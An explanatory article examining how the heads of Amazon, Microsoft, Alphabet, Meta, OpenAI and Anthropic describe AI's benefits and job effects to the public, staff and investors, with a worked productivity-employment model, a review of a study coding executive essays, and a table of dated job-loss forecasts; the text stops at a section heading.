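# How Big Tech chief executives talk about AI: promises of human benefit, job cuts and shareholder value

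## The companies, the audiences and the basic economics

In essays and interviews, the chief executives of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies often say that AI will help people do better work, speed up medicine and make whole countries richer. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, several of these companies have cut tens of thousands of jobs and spent record sums on data centres, the warehouses of specialised computers on which AI runs. Executives have at times told staff that AI means smaller teams, and told investors that it means more revenue at lower cost.

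Critics see the public promises as cover for cost-cutting. Defenders answer that one technology can help some workers, replace others and enrich shareholders at the same time. To judge between them, a reader needs to know who is speaking, to whom, and how higher productivity affects the number of jobs.

### Six companies and what they sell

Andy Jassy succeeded Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as chief executive in 2021. Besides its online shop, the company rents out computing power through Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division Jassy led before. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $200.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026. About $42 billion of that came from AWS, where sales grew 37 per cent in a year, compared with 16 per cent in the North American segment and 15 per cent in the international one. Advertising brought in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TheWrap's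 *Amazon Ad Revenue Rises 24% to $17.7 Billion in Q3*.

Satya Nadella has led Microsoft since 2014. The company sells Windows, the Office programs, the Azure cloud and AI assistants called Copilot, and it was an early backer of OpenAI. Microsoft charges per user for much of its office software, so a customer that cuts office staff may also buy fewer licences.

Sundar Pichai heads Alphabet, the parent company of Google. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising on Google's search pages and YouTube, and it also sells cloud computing and the Gemini AI models. Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and he controls a majority of its shareholder votes. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so AI has increased its revenue mainly by making adverts more effective.

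OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and sell little besides AI. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges developers for access to its models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which he founded with six others and which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over its rivals in June 2026 largely to its early focus on business customers. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year before, and said it had over 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months.

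Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the sale passed SpaceX's as the biggest ever. OpenAI was still private when Anthropic filed for its IPO in October, and Primack (2026), in *Anthropic files for its IPO*, expected Anthropic to go public first.

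Both younger companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Delaware law also requires these companies to report periodically on how they have served the people their conduct affects. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations, whose directors have no duty to weigh a stated public purpose.

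### Three audiences

Executives address three main audiences, usually through different channels. They reach the public and lawmakers through essays, interviews, open letters and testimony. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft together warned Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to design, according to Fortune's *C-Suite* coverage. Employees get memos and staff meetings, some of which the company publishes and others of which leak. Investors get earnings calls, the quarterly phone conferences where executives present results and take analysts' questions, and securities filings, the documents a company must submit to the market regulator.

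The consequences of a careless statement depend on where an executive makes it. A misleading sentence about revenue in a filing can bring a shareholder lawsuit, while an over-hopeful essay about curing disease is unlikely to. Executives writing memos to staff want good people to stay and know that a journalist may have the text by evening. Privately held companies don't have to hold public earnings calls, so outsiders know far less about what Altman tells OpenAI's investors than about what Jassy tells Amazon's.

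People who work in AI routinely describe their work differently to different listeners. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, held 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and found that they chose different descriptions for clients, colleagues, investors and relatives. One woman told her family that she sold data. They included only what they thought the listener needed, without deceit. Sociologists call this framing, which means choosing which aspects of a subject to stress, and so how an audience understands it. Anthis and colleagues use the term "strategic frame" for a description that a firm or industry adopts on purpose to advance its interests, such as Volkswagen's "people's car". Their interviewees were managers, data scientists and engineers, so the study shows how common the habit is in the trade but not what chief executives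 intend by it.

The same study used software to group words by how people used them in 371,312 newspaper articles that mentioned AI and related subjects, and in about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. In the newspapers, "productivity" was among the five words closest to a topic that the researchers labelled "Labor Costs". On Twitter, it was among the five closest to "Efficiency", next to "performance". These are only two topics out of many, but the difference fits the ordinary experience that managers and union officials understand the word differently.

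On the website for Anthropic's share sale, the founders wrote that AI, if managed well, could "greatly increase economic growth rates" and bring cures for major diseases within reach. In the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks for buyers of the shares, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

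Chakravorti complains that the prospectus mentions harms such as job displacement only where they might cost Anthropic money, and that it omits deskilling, the loss of ability in people who rely on a machine. He argues for a second document on the harms to everyone else. The point is fair, but a prospectus exists to tell investors about risks to their investment, so its omission of a Kenyan content moderator, one of his examples, is weak evidence about what Amodei thinks of her. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, made the opposite criticism in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that Anthropic played down the danger because it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

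The audiences also overlap. Employees of these companies often hold shares, and Revell notes that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of its offering for retail investors, members of the public buying for themselves. A memo about smaller teams reaches Wall Street within hours, so an executive who speaks to one group should expect the other two to hear it.

### Why productivity can rise while jobs fall

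Augmentation is the use of AI to help workers do more while they keep their jobs. Automation is the use of AI to do tasks that people used to do for pay. Displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring that follows when firms automate tasks. All three can happen in one office on the same day, because a job consists of many tasks. AI may write the first draft of a report, which automates that task and augments the analyst, who can now finish more reports. The firm may then decide it needs fewer analysts.

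Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers who each make 100 units a year, or 100,000 in all. AI raises labour productivity, meaning output per worker, by 25 per cent, to 125 units. The firm can now make 100,000 units with 800 workers, or keep all 1,000 and make 125,000. Productivity is the same in both cases, so an executive who says that AI has made the staff more productive would be telling the truth whether the firm kept all its workers or cut 200 jobs.

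The outcome depends on whether customers will buy more. Suppose that labour is the firm's only cost, that each worker costs $50,000 a year, and that the firm at first breaks even, making each unit for $500 and selling it for the same price. If AI cuts the cost of a unit to $400 and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price also falls by 20%, to $400.

How far sales respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *e*, which measures how strongly the quantity bought reacts to a change in price. With a constant elasticity, sales become 100,000 × 0.8^(−e). Each worker makes 125 units, so dividing sales by 125 gives the number of workers:

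employment = 1,000 × 0.8^(1−e)

| What the firm does | Price per unit | Units sold | Jobs | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps price and output as they were | $500 | 100,000 | 800 | $10 million |
| Passes on the saving, e = 0.5 | $400 | about 111,800 | about 894 | none |
| Passes on the saving, e = 1 | $400 | 125,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Passes on the saving, e = 2 | $400 | 156,250 | 1,250 | none |

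Productivity is the same in every row, but jobs range from 800 to 1,250. In the top row, the wage bill falls from $50 million to $40 million while revenue stays the same, and the $10 million difference goes to the owners.

The reasoning comes from the economist James Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), which treats employment in an industry as demand divided by output per worker. It sets the price equal to the wage divided by output per worker, as under full competition. A 1 per cent rise in output per worker then changes employment by about (e − 1) per cent, where e, the elasticity of demand, is the percentage rise in demand when the price falls by 1 per cent. Better technology therefore adds jobs in the industry if e is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1.

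He uses this to explain why employment in American cotton textiles grew and then shrank. During the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and the mills kept hiring. Later, employment of production workers at makers of broadwoven fabric fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade accounts for some of that loss, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand. When cloth was expensive, people had many uses for it that they could not afford, so each price cut raised sales sharply. Once most households had the clothes and curtains they wanted, further price cuts raised sales very little. In a shorter account for general readers, Bessen uses the same reasoning to argue that fears of automation are misplaced, though his model also predicts that employment will fall once demand is satisfied.

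Several of its assumptions favour workers. Labour is rarely the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of each unit and the other half does not change, the same AI tool cuts the price by only 10 per cent, and demand needs an elasticity of about 2.1, instead of 1, for the firm to keep all 1,000 people. The cost of the AI reduces the saving further. Some markets also have too little competition to make firms pass the saving on in lower prices, and there the outcome moves closer to the top row of the table.

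A firm that cuts its price wins customers from rivals as well as new buyers, so it may hire even while its industry as a whole loses jobs. Bessen's formula covers technology that makes workers more productive. He treats machines that replace workers completely as a separate and historically rare case, but his evidence predates the current generation of AI. If AI agents can do a whole job, extra demand requires more computing but not necessarily more staff.

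A chief executive's claim that AI will let the same people build more depends on demand for the extra output, so it will be truer of some departments than others. Customers may want much more software, but probably nobody wants more payroll processing.

### Four ways to show a gap between words and conduct

The simplest method is to compare what the same speaker tells different audiences. The statements need to be close in date and about the same question, or the differences may only reflect a change of subject. Fortune (2026) quotes a public letter in which Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". A fair comparison would be with anything he told investors about who will gain from AI, rather than with a passage on server costs.

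A forecast can also be checked against later events if the speaker gave a number and a date. "AI could eliminate many jobs" is too vague to be proved wrong, but a forecast that AI will eliminate a specific share of certain jobs within five years can be tested once the five years have passed.

Readers can compare a company's stated reason for cutting jobs with which jobs it cut and what it spent money on. If AI has taken over the work, the cuts should be concentrated in roles whose tasks AI now does, and the company should not refill those roles soon afterwards, at home or abroad. If the company needed cash, the timing of the cuts should track its spending on things like data centres. Both explanations can be true at once, which makes this the hardest of the comparisons to interpret.

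The last comparison is between a company's claim and a measurement by someone with no stake in it. A company may say that AI writes a large part of its code, and an outside researcher can test whether its programmers finish more work in the same hours. Loose definitions can make this comparison very misleading, because lines of code, hours saved and output per worker are different quantities and only the last is labour productivity.

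A gap found in any of these ways does not by itself prove insincerity. Plans change, sometimes within a quarter. Axios described Anthropic as ahead of its rivals in June 2026, but by October Mowshowitz was writing about a rough patch in which revenue grew "only" 45 per cent in three months. Executives of the same company also disagree with each other, and they leave. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Dean, for years one of Google's most senior AI scientists, left in a reshuffle that August. Comparing one person's promise with another's memo shows that the company was inconsistent, but not whether either person was lying.

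Lawyers also edit these statements, and legal risk can lead a company to say more about AI's dangers or less. US law gives listed companies some protection when a forecast goes wrong, provided they attached proper warnings, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. A company selling shares for the first time therefore has a strong reason to list every danger it can think of. It also has reason to be careful outside the filing. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The gloomiest warnings in a filing and the most optimistic claims in an essay may therefore both differ from what the chief executive would say privately.

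A private document from the same weeks that contradicts the public statement would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely get one except through leaks and court cases. Without one, a single mismatch is weak evidence, though a series of mismatches that all favour the speaker is much stronger.

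## What executives promise the public

Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg have each published long essays or open letters about AI under their own names. They could choose every word, unlike in an interview, so these texts are the clearest record of what each man wants the public to expect. All three men promise wealth and better health, but they differ over how many people will keep their jobs and who should help those who lose them.

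OpenAI stated its aim more bluntly in its 2018 charter, which commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economically valuable work is roughly paid work, so by this definition OpenAI will have AGI when its machines do most paid work better than people can. This is a standard of ability and not a plan for layoffs, because people may still do a task that a machine does better if the machine's time is worth more elsewhere. But the definition describes machines working on their own, whereas most of the later essays describe people doing more with a machine's help.

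### Abundance for everyone

Altman posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website in September 2024. Its boldest forecast was that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Three thousand days is a little over eight years, so nobody can call the forecast wrong before the 2030s.

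In the essay, Altman predicted enormous prosperity. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also warned that AI needs a great deal of energy and many chips, and that if it remains scarce, wars could break out and AI could become a tool for rich people. On this account, making computing power cheaper and more plentiful would prevent inequality, and OpenAI also needs this to grow.

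The following year, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. He proposed that developers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He did not explain how to prevent that concentration.

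Amodei was more specific about the benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He imagined "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He considered what it could do within five to ten years for physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work. His hopes include defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty.

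For each field, he tried to work out how much extra intelligence would help and what else would limit progress. Cells grow at their own speed, for example, and physicists lack data that only a bigger particle accelerator could supply. He therefore rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world within days. He also said he was much less confident about government than about medicine or poverty.

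In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg offered each person an AI that knows them well and helps them create things, have adventures and be better friends. He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output". The closest published match for the automation goal is OpenAI's charter, which does not mention a dole. Zuckerberg also expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, a forecast that suits Meta's business because the company makes its money from social networks.

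In a blog post at the end of 2025, "Looking Ahead to 2026", Nadella asked people to think of AI as scaffolding for human potential, not a substitute for it. That message suits Microsoft's business, because the company charges for office software by the user.

### From lamplighters to taxes

In "The Intelligence Age", Altman expected significant change in labour markets, "good and bad", but wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. He said he had no fear that people would run out of things to do. Nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter, he argued, and a lamplighter who saw the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable.

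McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, admired the essay but objected that the lamplighter already lived amid unimaginable prosperity and had no access to it. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective disputed the history, calling lamplighting a particularly bad example of a job happily lost. The analogy also compares the lamplighter with people who live a century later, leaving out what he did for a living in the years after electric light arrived.

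By 2025 Altman's tone on jobs was harder. In *The Gentle Singularity* he listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the very hard parts of the transition. But he also wrote that the world would get rich so fast that governments could consider policies they could never afford before, though he named none. He pointed out that people found new work after the industrial revolution. A farmer from a thousand years ago, he wrote, would think that many of us have fake jobs, and he hoped that the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us and feel just as important to the people doing them. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* compared the essay with Amodei's much gloomier interviews and summarized its position as new jobs plus a universal income.

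Amodei has written about jobs twice, fifteen months apart, and was more pessimistic the second time. In 2024 he argued that as long as AI is better at only 90 per cent of a job, workers will concentrate on the other 10 per cent, become far more productive and earn more. Workers who do only a tenth of each task can finish ten times as many, so everyone keeps a job only if customers want ten times the output. Amodei assumed that demand would exist, at least for a while. He thought AI would eventually become so capable and so cheap that the present economic system would no longer make sense. He mentioned a universal basic income as a small part of the answer and said he had no clear solution.

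He returned to the question in January 2026, in an essay whose length Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, put in the headline. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, retold the history of farming, which once occupied 90 per cent of Americans and now needs only a few per cent. Machines at first made farm workers more productive and raised their wages. When the machines could do nearly everything, workers moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei wrote that he would bet "pretty strongly" against the same thing happening with AI, for four reasons:

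- AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did. In about two years it went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers.
- It covers a much wider range of abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar skills, so a graduate shut out of one could move to another, but not if AI disrupts all three together. AI will also be good at many of the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones.
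- It seems to be climbing the ladder of ability from the bottom. It may therefore hit people of lower intellectual ability in every trade, and they can't retrain their way out of that.
- Its gaps close quickly. Earlier machines left people something to do, such as loading the raw material, whereas AI companies measure each weakness and train the next model to remove it.

Speed makes the transition more painful, but Amodei concedes that it doesn't prevent eventual recovery. The claim about ability rests mainly on the progress of Anthropic's own models. Breadth and the closing of gaps weaken his earlier optimism most, because breadth removes the places where displaced workers would go and closing the gaps shrinks the 10 per cent of work that was supposed to keep them busy.

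He also answered the argument from comparative advantage, which holds that people can find work even when AI is better at everything, because AI's time is best spent where its lead is greatest. He said that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, the trouble of dealing with them could outweigh the gain from hiring them, and any wages might be very low.

Amodei's remedies in this essay go well beyond Altman's. He called for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warned other billionaires that if they opposed a well-designed tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". He suggested that rich companies might one day keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of economic value. He also distinguished between businesses using AI for "cost savings", meaning the same output with fewer people, and for "innovation", meaning more output with the same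 people. Anthropic might steer customers towards innovation, he wrote, but any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both, an unusually direct admission for these essays that the author's company will sell to firms that want fewer staff.

### Zuckerberg's argument that AI will add jobs

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the open letter Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, makes the most detailed public case that AI will create more work than it destroys. Without naming a rival, he wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

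He begins by claiming that superintelligence will contribute most through invention, not automation. A person can ask only a limited number of questions in a day, he reasons, but an AI could invent an unlimited number of valuable things on that person's behalf, from a drug for a sick relative to a better way of running a business. His argument relies on a sharper distinction between invention and automation than exists. Inventors have always put much of their effort into labour-saving machines, and an AI that designs a better warehouse robot is inventing and automating at once.

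Zuckerberg then describes a race between companies, which use AI to automate tasks, and individuals, who use it to learn skills and do more. If automation moves faster, people lose their jobs and go through a difficult period before they find others. If individuals keep pace, they will be able to do many new things before their current jobs change. He believes the result depends partly on which laboratories lead, and that the transition would be much harder if those automating office work were ahead. He cites unspecified "recent statistics" as evidence that individuals may be keeping up.

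Computing power, or compute, will always be finite, however clever AI becomes, so using it for one purpose means not using it for another. If people can use AI to invent very valuable things, it will make more sense to use scarce compute for that than for automating existing jobs.

This is comparative advantage again, applied to chips. The argument is sound, but scarcity protects a job only while the compute needed to replace the worker costs more than the worker does. Suppose an hour of a clerk's time costs an employer $30, and an AI can do the same work with $1 of compute. Inventors who want the same chips will bid up the price, but it would have to rise more than thirtyfold before the clerk was cheaper. High prices would also encourage companies to build more data centres, which would bring the price back down.

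Zuckerberg promises to make compute cheap. He commits Meta to free versions for billions of people, an auction meant to give paying users the lowest possible price, and enough capacity for everyone. These measures would all weaken the scarcity his argument about jobs depends on. If Altman is right that intelligence will eventually cost little more than the electricity to run it, compute will protect hardly any jobs.

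The letter ends its case on jobs with Zuckerberg's forecast that companies may shrink, as they did when technology firms succeeded the industrial giants, but that there will be more of them and so no fewer jobs overall. If 100 firms with 1,000 employees each shrank to 200 people, the economy would need another 400 firms of that size to keep the same 100,000 jobs.

Zuckerberg relies on demand to create new firms, since he thinks people's appetite for new experiences is infinite. In Bessen's model of employment, this means assuming that demand will never run out the way it did for cotton cloth. The assumption is more plausible for a whole economy, where new products keep appearing, than for any one industry. It doesn't settle how many people the new firms will hire, because he also expects small groups with AI agents to run companies "at significant scale". His examples of future jobs include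 one-person studios designing toys or furniture, and personal biologists who work out treatments for individual patients. He predicts more employment "over time" but gives no number or date to check this against, and he doesn't mention Meta's own job cuts.

### What Zuckerberg left out

The marketing trade site PPC Land counted the words in Zuckerberg's 6,542-word letter and found 95 uses of "will", 30 of "should" and 22 of "would". Expressions of doubt such as "may", "could" and "perhaps" appear 48 times in all, and "could" is most frequent in the passages on job displacement and on AI that improves itself. Zuckerberg was therefore more careful about jobs than about promises such as a superintelligent tutor for everyone. The 95 uses of "will" prove little by themselves, because a letter about the future has to use the future tense and PPC Land counted no comparable letters.

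In his letter, Zuckerberg explains what the computers are for but not who pays for them. The words "advertising", "Facebook" and "Instagram" don't appear, and the only dollar figure is the $50,000 bonus that teachers received in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data centre. Twelve days before the letter, Meta had reported quarterly advertising revenue of $59.36 billion and capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, of $31.08 billion.

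PPC Land also offers a counter-example to the claim that scarce compute will go to invention. Meta's Advantage+ tools choose the audience, placement and budget for an advertising campaign, choices that media buyers used to make by hand. By the second quarter of 2026, the tools were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, the largest figure Meta has disclosed for any of its AI systems.

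Zuckerberg could fairly reply that he was writing about superintelligence, and that he had described routine work as something for early AI. He could add that a shopkeeper who could never afford a media buyer can now run a decent campaign, and that this is the sort of empowerment he has in mind. The $75 billion measures what advertisers spent through the tools, not how much labour the tools replaced. Even so, Meta earns a great deal from AI that automates work, and he does not mention this in the letter.

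### A study of fourteen texts

Critics who quote selected passages can be suspected of choosing only those that fit their argument. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to avoid this by setting rules in advance for whom to include and how to read them. He uses "doctrine" to mean an excessive, often uncritical trust that technology is an inherently superior way to solve complicated social problems.

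He defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people. It includes chief executives and chief technology officers at the chipmaker Nvidia and at the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI model market (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). He added the managing partners of four large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and included Zuckerberg and Elon Musk for their influence. In March 2025 he searched for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words that these people had published since 2017, and found 32. He kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

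He then labelled sentences with codes. Twelve codes are for sentences that express the doctrine, three for each of its four parts: treating social problems as technical ones, preferring quick fixes, believing that technology beats every alternative, and having a near-religious faith in it. Each of these codes has an opposite for sentences that contradict the idea. Ten more codes are for how an author responds to a worry about AI, such as by admitting the risk, proposing a technical or non-technical remedy, or dismissing the worry as scaremongering. His sample sentence, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", gets two codes, one for making technology the driver of progress and one for a utopian future.

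To score a text, he counts each code per 1,000 words and multiplies by a weight of 1 or 2, with the heavier weight for ideas that he considers central or especially forceful. Adding up the two sides gives a pro-technology total and an anti-technology total, from which he calculates two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

Adherence shows which way a text leans. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for one that gives both sides equal weight. The paper works through an imaginary text of 2,000 words:

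| Element of the text | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 sentences making technology the driver of progress | 3 per 1,000 words × 2 | 6 |
| 4 sentences putting efficiency first | 2 per 1,000 words × 1 | 2 |
| Pro-technology responses to worries | assumed | 2 |
| Pro total | | 10 |
| Sentences contradicting the doctrine | assumed | 1 |
| Critical responses to worries | assumed | 4 |
| Anti total | | 5 |

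Adherence is 10 − 5 = 5, and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. The text leans towards technology but includes a fair amount from the other side.

The typical real text leaned moderately towards technology and was fairly one-sided, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were at one extreme, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were at the other. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* was the only text in which the author acknowledged no concerns. In 10 of the 14 texts, the author both promised something close to utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable engine of progress. Pérez-Urbina's main example is "The Intelligence Age", in which Altman wrote that everyone's lives could become better than anyone's life is now and described human history as a march towards the computer chip. Pérez-Urbina argues that combining these two ideas makes huge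 investment look natural and caution look like hostility to progress.

In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted some risk, then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology. Pérez-Urbina calls the version that ends in a technical fix "particularly insidious" because repeating it makes more technology seem the obvious answer to harm from technology.

Five of the seven authors became more pro-technology between their first text and their second, and four of those five also became more one-sided. For example, Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* in 2020 that AI needed regulation, and that good rules would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. In a February 2025 text for the AI Action Summit in Paris, he wanted policy that deals with risks "without stymying innovation". Pérez-Urbina attributes the general shift to rapid technical progress after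 ChatGPT, a rush of investment and political rivalry with China.

The finding about trends is the weakest because it rests on two texts per author, often written for very different occasions. Amodei's first text was a speech to a government summit on AI safety and his second was an essay on AI's benefits, so their scores would differ even if he had never changed his mind. Altman's adherence rose sharply within two months of 2024, between an opinion piece in *The Washington Post* and a post on his own blog. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that such differences may reflect the audience rather than a change of conviction.

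His choice of weights also affects the scores. Proposing a technical remedy for a risk adds two points to the pro side, as much as dismissing the risk. A chief executive who calls for more research on controlling AI therefore scores as more devoted to technology. Merely reporting a critic's worry adds one point. The finding about risk also covers every text that mentioned a risk, including Amodei's safety speech, so it can't distinguish uncritical enthusiasts from cautious ones.

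Six of the 14 texts are by chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and six more are by investors. The study includes nothing by Zuckerberg, Jassy, Nadella, Musk or Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Pérez-Urbina collected his material in March 2025, before the publication of *The Gentle Singularity*, Amodei's second essay and both of Zuckerberg's letters. The study is good evidence that the heads of AI companies and their backers share a way of writing, but much weaker evidence of how that writing has developed since.

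### The case that the optimism is sincere

The wording and timing of Altman's "The Intelligence Age" can't show whether he wrote it out of conviction, to help sell shares in OpenAI, or both. Siegler wondered about the timing in *An AI Call to Arms*, since OpenAI was then raising more than $6 billion, but he also considered more ordinary explanations, such as a little spare time after a busy few weeks. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) was harsher, and found that many of Altman's statements seemed more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future, though it allowed that he might still believe them.

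Better evidence comes from statements that would hurt the speaker's interests if people acted on them. Amodei has made the most such statements. He asked for heavier taxes, perhaps on his own industry, and named AI companies among the groups most likely to misuse AI to seize power, behind China's ruling Communist Party and some other governments. He also reported that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He had explained earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that he usually avoids describing AI's benefits because it looks like propaganda, and because he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", investors' slang for praising what you own.

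His warnings about jobs are weaker evidence of his candour, because business customers can also read a forecast that AI could soon displace half of entry-level office workers as a description of a very capable product.

Zuckerberg made one such concession in his letter. He promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing AI models because, he said, nobody, himself included, should be the sole decision-maker. But he controls a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who displeased him.

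Pérez-Urbina's categories allow that some of these promises may be sincere. He calls a milder strain Benign Techno-Optimism. Its authors make grand promises but deny that technology brings progress by itself, and they propose laws and institutions as well as technical fixes. His two examples are an essay by Suleyman on containing AI and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The label fits Amodei's essay imperfectly, because he wrote that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable, while insisting that people would have to fight for democracy and a fair share for poor countries.

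Pérez-Urbina, who describes himself as a concerned techno-optimist, also warns that this tempered optimism could help the industry stay in charge of its own oversight. He proposes to judge that optimism by what the companies do, including whether their investment priorities and treatment of their own workers match their promises of shared prosperity.

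## Forecasts of mass job loss and their reversal

The same executives have often been blunter about jobs in interviews and on stage than in their essays. Several spent years predicting heavy job losses, and from May 2026 most of them softened their forecasts. Their remarks changed less than headlines describing a retreat suggest, and some speakers shifted more than others.

### The predictions

In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, Altman was telling people, "My job is to help people destroy jobs," according to Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI*. He was just as blunt with *The Atlantic* in 2023, when he said that jobs would "definitely" disappear and complained that many people in AI pretended it would only ever supplement human work. In June 2025 he told his brother Jack on the podcast *Uncapped* that "a lot of jobs will go away", but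 added that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not believe this would ever run out. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, treats this answer as a prediction that Altman later withdrew, although half of it was reassurance. None of the three remarks included a number or a date.

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei urged companies and politicians to stop "sugarcoating" the danger. That November he made the same case on *60 Minutes*, naming consultants, lawyers and financial analysts. In December he told the New York Times DealBook Summit that the market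 alone could not solve the problem and that governments would have to help retrain workers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Boss Warns AI Job Losses Are Coming* (2025).

Amodei's forecast covered half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but it became broader as other people repeated it. Rogelberg left out "entry-level" and wrote that he had predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, wrote that he had said AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. By June 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was calling it "ridiculous" that AI would eliminate half of all jobs, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

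Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline. He had told the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024 that AI models "are fundamentally labor-replacing tools". In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff.

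Huang has disagreed throughout, expecting AI to leave the number of jobs about the same and to reward employees who adopt it. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2026, he said that people had once told students to avoid radiology because computers would soon read the scans, but that radiologists are now in short supply. He argued that reading scans is one task in a radiologist's job, which is to care for patients. Gizmodo doubts that he has been consistent, because he once said Nvidia's aim was technology "such that nobody has to program". But he added that everybody in the world would then be a programmer, which fits his later view reasonably well. He also has a commercial interest in this view, since Nvidia's sales depend on the public tolerating data centres.

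| Speaker | Date | Forecast | When anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2023 | Jobs will "definitely" go away | No date given |
| Amodei | May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20 per cent | From May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Most computer-based white-collar tasks fully automated | From February to August 2027 |
| Huang | Repeatedly | No effect on the number of jobs | No date given |

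### The turn of May to July 2026

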